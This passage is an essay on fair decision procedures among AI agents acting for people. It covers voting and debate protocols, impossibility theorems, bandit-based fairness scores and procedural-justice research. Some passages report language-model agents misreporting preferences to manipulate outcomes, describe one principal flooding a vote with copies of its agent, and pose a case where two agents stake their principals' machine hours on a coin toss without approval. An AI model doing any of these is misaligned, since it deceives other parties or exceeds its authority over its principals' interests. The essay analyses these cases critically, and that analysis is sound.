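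On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but counting votes can't show which one. An operator with reliable test results should use the best model rather than a vote. The choice of procedure also matters to the losers, because on Estlund's view a mistaken result binds them only if the procedure was the most accurate one that people could generally accept.

### Voting or talking it through

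Agents can also discuss a question before deciding. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ending such a discussion. Under consensus, three agents debated until they all agreed, or accepted a two-thirds majority if time ran out. Under voting, they talked for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the answers. The agents ran the same model with different expert personas, and had to decide whether a statement about Japanese law followed from the articles they were given. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three years of questions.

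| Model | One agent | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Consensus did better with the two larger models and voting with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models can correct one another, while smaller ones give in too easily. That is plausible, but four models and 264 questions are not much evidence. The results also show that a group can do worse than one agent. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, adding agents helped slightly, but longer discussions reduced accuracy. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), an earlier study of Llama 3 models, found that consensus worked better for questions that needed knowledge and voting worked better for logic problems. The best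 protocol may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

Another approach is to compare the agents' reasons instead of counting their answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, found the points where the agents' reasoning diverged and had another model judge which branch was better. This beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average. It also gave the right answer on 65% of the school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right. The tests used small models, so the gain could differ with stronger ones. The approach makes sense for questions of fact, because an agent with a good argument should be able to win even if it is outnumbered.

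### When the order of votes decides

Being outnumbered matters more in votes on preferences, where a minority can't prove the majority wrong. But with three or more options, there may be no clear majority. Suppose the lab, the company and a charity share a machine, and their agents rank three maintenance windows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
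| Company | Afternoon | Night | Morning |
| Charity | Night | Morning | Afternoon |

Two of the three agents prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to night, and two prefer night to morning. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. If all rankings are equally likely, three voters choosing among three options produce such a cycle one time in 18.

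If the operator holds two votes in succession, the order decides the winner:

- Morning against afternoon, then the winner against night: night wins.
- Afternoon against night, then the winner against morning: morning wins.
- Night against morning, then the winner against afternoon: afternoon wins.

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result without changing any votes. Giving all three agents an equal vote isn't enough to make the procedure fair.

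No rule that treats the three agents alike and the three windows alike can pick a winner from these ballots without using chance. Each window comes first once, second once and third once, and relabelling the windows and agents in rotation gives the same set of ballots. The operator could draw the order by lot, which would give each window a one-third chance of winning. The result would then be fair in the same way as a lottery between equal claims.

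Choosing which options reach the ballot gives even more power than choosing their order. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives who each tried to get the most points for their own group. The first representative chose the one plan that all three would vote on. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative wanted a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The rule required unanimity, so the second representative's veto left the groups with their original points. Under majority rule, the plan would have passed by two votes to one, and the second group would have lost 9 points.

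In 60 such games with Qwen3-Next-80B, the proposer offered a plan that benefited everyone only six times, even though it was reminded that it needed all three votes. When it could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, it did so 31 times out of 60. Many good plans therefore never came to a vote, but the voters responded sensibly to every plan they saw. They accepted all 37 that benefited everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

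In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali found that majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, all 15 of which cost one group points, while unanimity passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. Unanimity protected each group from losses, but it favours whoever likes what happens if no plan passes, much as bargaining favours whoever loses least if talks fail.

### Two impossibility theorems

A natural response to the cycle is to look for a better voting rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

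- It turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, so that if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.
- How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Majority voting on pairs of options breaks the first condition when the results form a cycle. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, breaks the third condition. Suppose three agents use it to choose one of four days for an upgrade, giving 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second, 1 to their third and none to their last. Two agents rank the days Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday. The third agent ranks them Tuesday, Monday, Wednesday, Thursday. Monday wins with 8 points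 to Tuesday's 7.

If the third agent instead submits Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Monday, then Monday drops to 6 points and Tuesday wins with 7. Each agent still ranks Monday and Tuesday in the same order as before, but the group's order has reversed. The third agent has also got its favourite day by misreporting its other preferences.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this kind of opportunity is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers every deterministic rule that picks a single winner from at least three possible winners and lets voters rank the options in any order. Any such rule is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation, meaning that in at least one situation a voter can gain by misreporting its preferences.

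The theorem does not apply to votes between two options, where majority rule is strategy-proof. With more options, a rule can still be strategy-proof if the agents' preferences are restricted. For example, if each agent has a favourite hour for the upgrade and prefers times closer to it, the operator can choose the middle favourite. With favourites of 9:00, 14:00 and 22:00, the upgrade happens at 14:00. The agent that wants 9:00 can change this only by naming a time after 14:00, which would make the result worse for it. The theorem also does not apply to second-price auctions, because every bidder prefers to pay less.

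Neither theorem refutes pure procedural justice. Arrow's theorem is a serious problem for the idea that a vote reveals what the group wants, because that idea treats the group's will as a criterion independent of the vote. The political scientist William Riker used the theorem against this idea in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). But someone who thinks an equal say makes the result fair needs only a fair rule, even if the group has no will of its own. Several rules might be fair if the operator chooses one before seeing the ballots.

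The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is more troublesome in practice. If the rules require an agent's true ranking, a false one breaks them, though the operator may be unable to prove it. If the rules allow any ballot, a strategic one is within the rules, and the result can still be fair on the pure view, provided the agents are about equally able to vote strategically. If only the company's agent can work out how to exploit the Borda count, the company has more influence than the other principals despite having the same number of votes.

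### Do language models vote strategically?

The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not that a given agent will find them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models find them, using 600 small elections with three to five options under five voting rules. In each election, the model receives its true preferences and the other four voters' ballots. A program checks every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, for any that would improve the result for it. Such a ballot exists in exactly half the elections.

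The paper reports only baselines, with no model results. A voter that is always honest never manipulates the result. One that votes at random manipulates it in 22% of the elections where manipulation is possible. That rate ranges from about 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. The random voter also submits a dishonest ballot in 93% of the elections where dishonesty can't help, so the test can distinguish a strategic voter from a confused one.

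The closest evidence from actual models comes from matching markets. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* gave agents full information about everyone's preferences. They mostly told the truth under two strategy-proof mechanisms but misreported strategically under the Boston mechanism, where a participant that lists a popular first choice can lose its second choice too. Under a more complicated mechanism that can also be manipulated, their misreports often backfired.

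It seems likely that agents would sometimes exploit a simple voting rule too, although the strategies in a vote differ from those in a matching market. Newer models may also be better at exploiting one. An operator should therefore test the models and the voting rule together, rather than assume that a rule is safe because older models failed to exploit it.

Even an honest agent might cast a ballot that doesn't reflect its principal's preferences. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the order of the options changed how GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted. If all the agents favour whichever option comes first, the person who writes the list has an advantage.

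### One agent, one vote?

Suppose the lab and the charity each send one agent to vote on the maintenance window, and the company sends three copies of its agent. The company has three of the five votes and can decide the result by itself. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur about systems in which one participant can pretend to be many.

In a vote on preferences, the obvious solution is to count principals instead of agents. The case for an equal say is that each person has interests at stake, and copying an agent doesn't add another such person. *Generative AI voting* (2026) considers AI assistants that could represent people who abstain. A person with five assistants would have no better claim to five votes than a person with one.

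Giving each principal an equal vote works only if the operator can verify who is behind each agent, because a company could register its copies under different names. Equal votes also aren't always fair. The principals may have unequal claims if the lab paid for two thirds of the machine, or if the charity's work would stop during maintenance while the others' could continue.

In a vote on facts, copies of the same model add little information. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that as the number of copies grows, their vote converges on the answer the model gives most often to that question. On a yes-or-no question, the vote of enough copies will almost always be right if the model is right 60% of the time, and almost always wrong if the model is right 40% of the time.

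In a test of 13 models on school mathematics, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five copies was right 34.1% of the time. Most of the models had to answer before reasoning, which helps to explain the low scores. Accuracy rose by about 26.5 percentage points when the copies could see one another's answers and revise their own, but seeing the answer of one other copy helped as much as seeing the answers of 29 others.

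Copies can also outweigh better evidence. The majority of the five independent voters, who are each right 70% of the time, is right 83.7% of the time. If copies that always agree replace three of those voters, the copies decide every vote and the majority's accuracy falls to 70%.

Limiting each principal to one vote wouldn't prevent this, because three principals might all use the same model. On a question of fact, their three votes could be worth little more than one. They should still have three votes on the maintenance window, because the lab, the company and the charity have different schedules even if they use the same model. Two different models working for the lab might offer useful second opinions on a question of fact, but they should share a single vote on when the machine shuts down.

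## Can equal influence over a decision be measured?

Giving each principal one vote doesn't give them equal influence if the same side always wins. Suppose the lab, the company and the charity vote every evening on whether their shared machine will use setting A or B overnight. If the lab and the company always prefer A and the charity always prefers B, the charity loses every vote.

Caiata and colleagues, inspired by Rawls's pure procedural justice, propose a way to measure influence over repeated decisions like this one. They use a model called a multi-agent multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In each round, one option is chosen and every agent receives its own reward from it, between 0 and 1. The rewards vary by chance, and at first nobody knows their averages. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2021) proposed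 this version of the bandit problem. Because the agents want different things, there may be no single best option, so the aim is to find a fair *policy*, which gives each option a probability of being chosen.

In the machine example, let an agent's reward be the fraction of its overnight jobs that finish. Under A, the lab and the company each finish 60% of their jobs and the charity finishes 10%. Under B, the lab and the company each finish 50% and the charity finishes 90%.

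### The score

With N agents, each agent is entitled to direct 1/N of the probability. Caiata and colleagues call a policy procedurally fair if we can divide its probability into N equal shares, one per agent, and assign each share entirely to that agent's favourite option or options. The procedural fairness score is the largest part of the probability that we can assign in this way. If no agent has tied favourites, it comes to

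score = Σₖ min(pₖ, nₖ/N)

where pₖ is the probability of option k and nₖ is the number of agents that like k best.

Two of the three agents like A best, so the only procedurally fair policy chooses A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Always choosing B scores 1/3, because the lab and the company have no probability to direct to A and only the charity's third counts. The table compares these policies with the one that makes the three agents' expected rewards equal.

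| Policy | Chance of A | Lab and company, each | Charity | Total reward | Procedural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedurally fair | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Most equal | 4/9 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Highest total | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.33 |

### Drawing a dictator

The simplest way to carry out the procedurally fair policy is to draw one agent at random each evening and use its favourite setting. Theorists call this uniform random dictatorship. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends a version called lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly selected vote decides. Saunders considers it democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome.

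Random dictatorship is strategy-proof. An agent's ballot matters only if the operator draws it, and then it decides the outcome, so the agent should name its true favourite. Gibbard's earlier theorem covers only deterministic votes, but in 1977 he proved a companion result for rules that use chance. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) summarises it as showing that, if agents have no ties in their rankings, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof rules that are also ex post efficient, meaning that they never pick an option when another would be better for everyone. Only the uniform version, in which every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, treats all agents equally.

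The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff objected that deciding by lot doesn't give every citizen an equal chance of getting their way. In the example, the lab gets its favourite setting two nights in three and the charity only one night in three. Saunders (2006) replies that this follows from treating each person equally, because groups then get their way in proportion to their size. The reply seems right if the aim is equal influence. Tossing a fair coin between A and B would give all three agents the same chance of getting their favourite, but it would score only 5/6, because the lab and the company together would have no more influence than the charity alone.

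### Conflicts with equality and welfare

No policy in the example is at once procedurally fair, as equal as possible and best for total reward. Caiata and colleagues prove that such conflicts can arise with any number of agents and any number of options, provided there are at least two of each. In their proof, one agent gains only from the first option, and gains less from it than each of the others gains from the second. Suppose there are five agents, and the lone agent's reward is 0.5 while each of the others' is 1. Equal influence gives the first option a 20% chance. Equal rewards require a 67% chance, to make up for the lone agent's smaller gain, and the highest total requires never choosing the first option.

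These proofs show that the standards can conflict. To measure how much they conflict on average, Caiata and colleagues computed the best policy by each standard in 7,776 simulated settings with two to ten agents and two to ten options. They scored each policy by all three standards, with 1 as the best possible result. The table also includes a policy that maximises Nash welfare, the product of the agents' expected rewards.

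| Policy | Procedural | Equality | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedurally fair | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Most equal | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Highest total | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Caiata and colleagues conclude that procedural fairness requires sacrificing very little equality or welfare, while policies that aim at equality or welfare make influence much less equal.

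The equality column is weak support for this, because the equality score stays high even when rewards are quite unequal. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between agents' rewards (less any gap that no policy could avoid), and squaring a gap below 1 makes it smaller. Always choosing B on the shared machine, which leaves the charity at 0.9 and the others at 0.5, still scores 0.89. Even the policies that ignored equality scored 0.96 or more in the simulations.

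The welfare result is more informative, but the average includes many settings with little or no disagreement. In 648 of the 7,776 settings, every agent likes every option equally, so any policy gets the maximum on all three scores. In others, the agents rank the options almost identically. On the shared machine, where the agents do disagree, the procedurally fair policy achieves 79% of the highest possible total.

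### The procedural core

Caiata and colleagues also show that equal influence has a kind of stability. They define an agent's decision share as the total probability of its favourite options. A coalition controls a part of the probability proportional to its size. It *blocks* a policy if, using only that part, it could give every member at least as large a decision share as the policy does, and at least one member a larger one. A policy that no coalition can block is in the *procedural core*.

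Always choosing B is not in the core, because it gives the lab and the company decision shares of zero, while together they control 2/3 of the probability and could put it all on A. Under the procedurally fair policy, the lab and the company already have decision shares of 2/3 each, the charity has 1/3, and no coalition can do better.

Every policy in the procedural core is procedurally fair, but when an agent has tied preferences, a procedurally fair policy can fall outside the core. Suppose one agent likes A and B equally and another likes only B. Choosing each option half the time scores 1 for procedural fairness, since the first agent's half can go to A. But the two agents together would block that policy, because always choosing B would raise the second agent's decision share from 1/2 to 1 without lowering the first's. Caiata and colleagues therefore pick the policy that maximises the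 product of the decision shares, which they prove is always in the core. In this example, that policy always chooses B.

The stability of a policy in the procedural core matters only as much as the agents value their decision shares. An agent that cares about its reward might join a coalition to abandon such a policy.

### Second choices

Suppose ten agents share a machine. Each agent has a special setting under which all of its own jobs finish and no other agent's do. A general setting finishes 99% of every agent's jobs. The procedurally fair policy gives each special setting a 10% chance and never uses the general one. Each agent then finishes 10% of its jobs on average, when all ten could have finished 99%.

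Caiata and colleagues prove that a procedurally fair policy gives each agent at least 1/N of the best reward that agent could get. In this case, each agent gets exactly 1/N. The policy is in the procedural core, but all ten agents would prefer a different one.

They defend ignoring second choices with an example of two children in a car, who both like the front seat best, then the back right, then the back left. If one child always sits in the back right while the other alternates between the front and the back left, both might be about equally satisfied overall, but only one ever gets the front seat. They argue that a good second choice can make up for lost reward but not for lost influence. They accept the resulting inefficiency for the sake of equal representation.

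The car example is persuasive because someone else has decided that the first child should settle for second best. But the ten agents would choose the general setting themselves if allowed. Allowing them to use their influence only on their favourites seems to restrict that influence rather than protect it.

Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, studied nearly the same requirement with money in place of probability. They prove that the result can't always be efficient if a group may spend each member's contribution only on that member's most preferred projects. They recommend a weaker requirement, under which each contribution goes only to projects its donor finds acceptable, and show that maximising Nash welfare meets it. Maximising Nash welfare would give the ten agents their general setting, but it would also choose B every night for the lab, the company and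 the charity, because the first two get some value from B. Caiata and colleagues wanted to rule out this kind of result.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes a method, MaxParC, for handling both cases. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means "I approve of this if fewer than 13% of voters don't." The operator works out who approves of what, draws one ballot at random, and, from the options approved on that ballot, picks the one with the most approval overall.

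If all ten agents rate the general setting at 50 and their own settings at 100, everyone approves of the general setting and it is certain to win. If six of them rate it at zero instead, the other four's approval no longer applies, and each agent keeps its 10% for its own setting. On the other machine, the lab and the company can rate B at zero and keep their two thirds for A.

An agent can still gain slightly by rating strategically. If nine agents rate the general setting at 50 and the tenth rates it at zero, the tenth gets its own setting 10% of the time and the general one otherwise, for an average of 0.991 instead of 0.99. The nine can prevent this by lowering their ratings to 10, which makes their approval depend on everyone joining. A holdout would then end the agreement and reduce its own average to 0.1.

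Some opportunity to gain by misreporting is hard to avoid. Brandl and colleagues cite a proof by Aanund Hylland that every efficient mechanism for their kind of problem, apart from a dictatorship, gives someone a reason to misreport. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) shows that it helps little to require honesty only from agents that are almost indifferent between their first and second choices. When most agents share a favourite, no such rule that is also ex post efficient can guarantee that favourite a much better chance than random dictatorship does. A defender of Caiata and colleagues can therefore fairly say that ignoring second choices secures honest reports.

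That defence doesn't apply to strength of preference in the bandit model, because the rewards are on a common scale and nobody has to report them. When the policy changes from always B to the procedurally fair one, the lab and the company each gain about 7 percentage points and the charity loses 53. Choosing among fixed options with known rewards also looks more like Rawls's allocative justice, where satisfaction can count, than like designing a society's institutions.

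### Is this a procedure?

The score depends only on the probabilities and the rewards, so an operator who chose A with probability 2/3 on a whim, without consulting the three principals, would score 1. Rawls requires that somebody actually carry out the procedure, but Caiata and colleagues ask only whether we can attribute the probabilities to the agents in equal shares.

One answer is that the policy is the procedure, and the setting drawn each night is the outcome. Only the draw makes A the right setting for tonight. The score then tests whether the draw is fair, much as we might test a coin, and a coin can be fair even if nobody consulted the players.

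This is a good defence of the policy as a lottery. But Caiata and colleagues also claim that it gives every agent an equal *voice*, and one of their own examples counts against this. A woman went to court over a traffic ticket and the judge dismissed it, but she left angry because the judge had never listened to her evidence. She got the result she wanted, so a score based on whether people get their favourite outcome would not reflect her complaint.

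Caiata and colleagues' algorithm for learning a fair policy also needs no reports from the agents. It tries each option once, then uses the rewards to keep a list, for each agent, of the options that might still be its favourites. It sometimes picks an option at random to keep learning, but does so less often over time. With one choice of its parameters, the chance of a random pick is 10% in round 100 and 1% in round 10,000. Caiata and colleagues count a round as a mistake if any agent's list differs from its true favourites, and they prove that, with high probability, mistakes become an ever smaller share of the rounds.

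Counting an algorithm's mistakes makes sense only if there is a right answer. The agents' average rewards determine which policies are procedurally fair before the first round, so the score is an independent criterion for policies. Random dictatorship is sure to satisfy that criterion if the operator knows every agent's favourite, which is perfect procedural justice. When the operator has to infer the favourites from noisy rewards, procedural justice is imperfect because no algorithm can be sure to get them right. Only the choice of tonight's setting is pure procedural justice.

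Caiata and colleagues could reply that they meant a score of 1 only as a necessary sign of equal voice, not as its definition. If the three agents had equal shares and each used its share on its favourite, the probabilities would have to be 2/3 and 1/3. An operator who claims to give everyone an equal say but always chooses B would therefore have to explain the discrepancy.

This is the best argument for using the score, but it holds only if agents can't trade or pool their influence. When the ten agents use MaxParC to agree on the general setting, each has exercised an equal say, yet the score is zero because the general setting is no agent's favourite. A low score is a reason to ask whether the agents chose a compromise or somebody imposed one.

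A high score also needs checking, and one way to check it is to change an agent's preferences. If the company came to prefer B, random dictatorship would cut the chance of A from 2/3 to 1/3. The operator who picked the probabilities on a whim would not change them, and the score would fall to 2/3. But an operator who secretly monitored everyone's rewards and adjusted the policy to match would also pass this test. The company would get the same probabilities as under random dictatorship, but it could not cast a ballot or correct the operator's view of what it wants.

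## To whom is a fair procedure owed when agents act for people?

To judge whether a procedure among AI agents is fair, we need to know whom it has to be fair to. Consider a woman who won her traffic case but left court angry because she had wanted the judge to listen to her. If she had sent an AI agent and the judge had ignored its evidence, she would still have had grounds for complaint, but it is less clear whether the agent would.

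Psychologists have studied complaints like hers since the 1970s, but they ask what makes people feel fairly treated, whereas Rawls asks what makes an outcome fair. A procedure can produce a fair outcome and still leave people feeling unfairly treated, or the reverse.

### What makes people feel fairly treated

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker staged mock disputes to compare two kinds of trial. In one, each side's own lawyer gathered and presented evidence. In the other, an investigator working for the judge did this for both sides. Participants tended to rate the first kind as fairer, even when they lost. The judge decided the case either way, so Thibaut and Walker concluded that people value control over the process, meaning what the judge hears, as well as control over the decision. Shor (2009), in *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games*, credits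 their 1975 book with the idea of "voice", the ability to have input into a decision.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler reviewed this research in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the finding that people often care more about whether an institution treats them fairly than about the result. Lind and Tyler suggested that a hearing also shows people that their group values them. In a later experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented afterwards, too late to change the target, still rated the procedure as fairer than students with no say did, but as less fair than students who commented beforehand did.

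Some people value a hearing even when it can't affect the decision, which partly answers Kaplow's doubt about whether anyone would. But that doesn't make such a hearing fair. An operator could exploit this by inviting comments that it never reads.

Economists have found that fair lotteries make people more willing to accept unequal results. Many of their experiments use the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies what people expect from language models that act for them in such games. It cites evidence that people often reject offers they consider unfair, even though this costs them money.

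*Fair Procedures* (Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, 2005) reports several variants, including one in which a lottery made the offer (described in Karni, Salmon and Sopher, 2007, *Individual sense of fairness*). People accepted an unequal offer more readily when the lottery was unbiased than when it was biased. In another game, *Fair Procedures* found that adding a fair lottery to the possible proposals had much the same effect on acceptance as adding an equal split. *Fairness versus efficiency* points out that anger at a greedy opponent can't fully explain this, because people also rejected offers from a biased lottery that the experimenters had imposed.

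These results fit the idea that a fair draw can make an unequal outcome fair, but people also accept results from draws that are far from fair. Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2012), in *Everyone Wants a Chance*, varied people's chances of becoming the proposer, which is usually the better role. The more unequal the chances, the less often people accepted a given offer. But Grimalda, Kar and Proto (2008) report that a 1% chance of becoming the proposer led to lower offers and more acceptances than no chance. An operator who wanted losers to accept their results without complaint could apparently get some of the benefit of a fair lottery by offering them a token chance.

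### Paying for a procedure

People can prefer one procedure to another even when they expect both to give the same result. In *Purely procedural preferences*, Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019) had 352 students work in pairs to divide 200 units, worth €6. The proposer could offer an equal split, or offer the responder 180 units and keep 20. The students compared the ultimatum game, where the responder could veto either offer, with one of two alternatives. In a yes-no game, the responder had to decide whether to veto the offer without seeing it. In a dictator game, the responder could express disagreement but not change the outcome.

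Given their own choices and their expectations about others, 140 of the students could expect the same payments under both procedures. Even so, 59% of them said they preferred one procedure, and 21% were willing to pay 15 cents for a better chance of getting it.

The students didn't necessarily want everyone to have more say. Of the 60 who compared the dictator game with the ultimatum game, 35 preferred the dictator game and four the ultimatum game. Even among the 25 responders, who would lose their veto in the dictator game, seven preferred it and three preferred the ultimatum game. Many who chose the dictator game gave efficiency as a reason.

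Shor's results seem to point the other way. Proposers dividing $10 could decide whether to give the other person a veto, and 33 of 54 online participants and 26 of 52 students did so, although it put their own money at risk. The results probably differ because the veto protected the responder only in Shor's game, where a proposer could otherwise keep all $10. Every offer in the experiment by Chlaß and colleagues gave the responder at least half, so a veto could only destroy money.

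### Whose claims are at stake?

We first have to ask whether an AI agent can itself be owed fair treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a suggestion, inspired by Rawls, that only a being capable of acting on principles of justice can make claims of justice. This condition is usually meant to exclude animals, but a language model that can apply such principles might meet it. That would not be enough, though, because something with nothing to gain or lose could meet it too. Whether any AI system has interests of its own is unsettled. If one did, some of the reasons for fair procedure would apply to it directly, but otherwise they apply to it only as a representative.

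Accuracy matters to whoever bears the loss from a mistake. If a marketplace's arbiter wrongly orders a $400 refund, the seller loses the money, while the seller's agent loses nothing. The arbiter should let the agent submit its records, but only because the seller might otherwise lose a case they ought to win.

The claims that deserve equal treatment also belong to the principals. Treating agents unequally can still wrong their principals. If an operator gives the lab's agent ten seconds to prepare a bid and the company's agent a minute, the lab may lose the computing hour as a result. But if the operator acknowledges one agent's sealed bid a second before the other's, and the delay can't affect the result, nobody has a complaint.

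Consent is a way of giving up a claim, so it must come from the person who holds the claim or someone they have authorised. An agent can therefore consent only on its principal's behalf.

Even people who consent in person may not feel better about losing. In an experiment reported in *Mutual agreement and procedural fairness* (Oechssler et al., 2026), a biased wheel gave one player a 3/4 chance of winning £10 and the other a 1/4 chance. The loser got nothing, but either player could then reject the result, leaving both with £1. Disadvantaged players who had agreed to the wheel were not significantly less likely to reject a loss than those who had been assigned to it. This didn't change when players had to state their agreement explicitly, or when a rejection left both with nothing. The first comparison was designed to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, so it could have missed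 a smaller one. Still, someone who knowingly agreed to the wheel has a weaker complaint than someone who had no choice, even if both are equally unhappy with the result.

When an agent speaks for a principal, the hearing is owed to the principal. Thibaut and Walker's participants valued a procedure in which lawyers spoke for them, which supports treating an agent as its principal's voice if the principal can instruct it. The feeling of being valued that Lind and Tyler describe is harder to delegate, because when one program reads another's message, the principal may never know that their views were heard.

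Dignity, too, belongs mainly to the principal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a just procedure should not require people to reveal personal information they find humiliating. If an operator made the lab's agent disclose a researcher's medical history to justify an urgent booking, it would humiliate the researcher even though only the agent answered the question. An insult that one agent sends another and no person reads seems to wrong nobody unless the agent can be wronged, though it could still change what the other agent decides.

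### Fairness as a signal

*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) proposes a way to measure how agents treat one another without assuming that they feel anything. Interactional fairness, a term from organisational psychology, covers interpersonal fairness (speaking to others with respect) and informational fairness (giving them clear, honest and adequate explanations). Binkyte treats this fairness as a signal that observers can read in an agent's messages.

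After an exchange, the agent that received a message rates from 1 to 5 how respectful the message was and how good its explanation was, using questions adapted from a scale for human workplaces. It also comments on the tone, quotes a notable phrase and suggests a better explanation. Agents can describe a moment of respect or disrespect, or keep a journal about the quality of explanations.

Binkyte scores an agent's treatment over many exchanges by averaging the two ratings for each exchange and adding up the results. This favors agents that have more exchanges. An agent with ten exchanges rated 2 would score 20, while one with three exchanges rated 5 would score 15. Dividing by the number of exchanges would fix this.

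In a pilot study, one GPT-4 agent proposed how to divide ten tokens and another accepted or rejected the offer. Binkyte varied the split, the tone, the explanation and whether the task was collaborative or competitive, and ran each of the 24 combinations five times. The table shows how many offers out of ten the second agent accepted across both kinds of task.

| Proposer's share – responder's share | Respectful, clear reason | Respectful, vague reason | Dismissive, clear reason | Dismissive, vague reason |
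|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| 6–4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The split mattered most, but tone also made a difference. The responding agent accepted all 20 respectful offers of an equal split but only 13 of the 20 dismissive ones. Binkyte concludes that tone matters more in collaborative tasks and explanations matter more in competitive ones, but five runs per combination are too few to establish this. The instructions also told the responding agent to assess tone and justification, so some of the effect may come from the agent following those instructions.

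Giving a reason didn't make up for rudeness. In one rejected offer of an equal split, the proposer explained that its tasks were "the most complex and critical". The explanation was clear enough to score 4 out of 5, but it also contributed to the insult.

A principal might not be pleased with an agent that turned down half the tokens because of the other agent's tone, since the principal would be worse off if no better offer followed. The three accepted 6–4 offers are also worrying, because the responding agent gave up a token on the proposer's polite assurance that it would do more of the work. Politeness between agents is poor evidence that their principals got a fair deal, but Binkyte's ratings could be useful where people read the messages or work alongside the agents, since those people can be insulted or misled.

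### When neither principal has seen the procedure

Suppose a lab and a company are each entitled to five of the last ten hours available this month on a shared machine. Overnight, their agents notice that switching between jobs wastes time, and they agree to toss a coin for all ten hours. The toss is fair, and the lab loses. The lab and the company first hear about the agreement the next morning.

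Consent matters here because the ten hours already had a fair division, in which each principal had a claim to five. An operator with authority over the machine might reasonably toss a coin for a single spare hour without asking anyone. But a toss for all ten hours can replace the fair division only if both principals gave up their claims, so we need to ask whether their agents did that for them.

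One argument for holding principals to procedures their agents accept is that people use agents to avoid approving every step. A principal who had to study each procedure in advance might gain little from delegating. The law often takes this view. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. A human agent can also bind a principal even when it exceeds its instructions, if the principal led the other side to believe that the agent had the authority.

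Fairness to the company is another reason to hold the lab to the result. If the lab could keep all ten hours when it won the toss but go back to five when it lost, it would get 7.5 hours on average and the company only 2.5. Asking the principals to approve the toss afterwards creates the same problem, because only the winner will approve.

The case against is that permission to schedule jobs doesn't include permission to gamble with the hours. Lawyers make many tactical decisions for their clients, but the client decides whether to settle. Staking all of the lab's remaining time looks more like settling a case than choosing a tactic. The law's answer doesn't resolve this, since a rule about who bears a loss can be sensible even if that person never agreed to the risk.

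A prediction that the lab would agree is not an agreement, even if its agent knew the lab would have said yes, just as predicting the result of a toss is not the same as holding the toss. A good prediction may be enough for small matters, such as borrowing a friend's pen. Both agents accepted, but that doesn't help much. They may share the same blind spot about gambling if they run on the same model, and the company's agent can't give up the lab's hours in any case.

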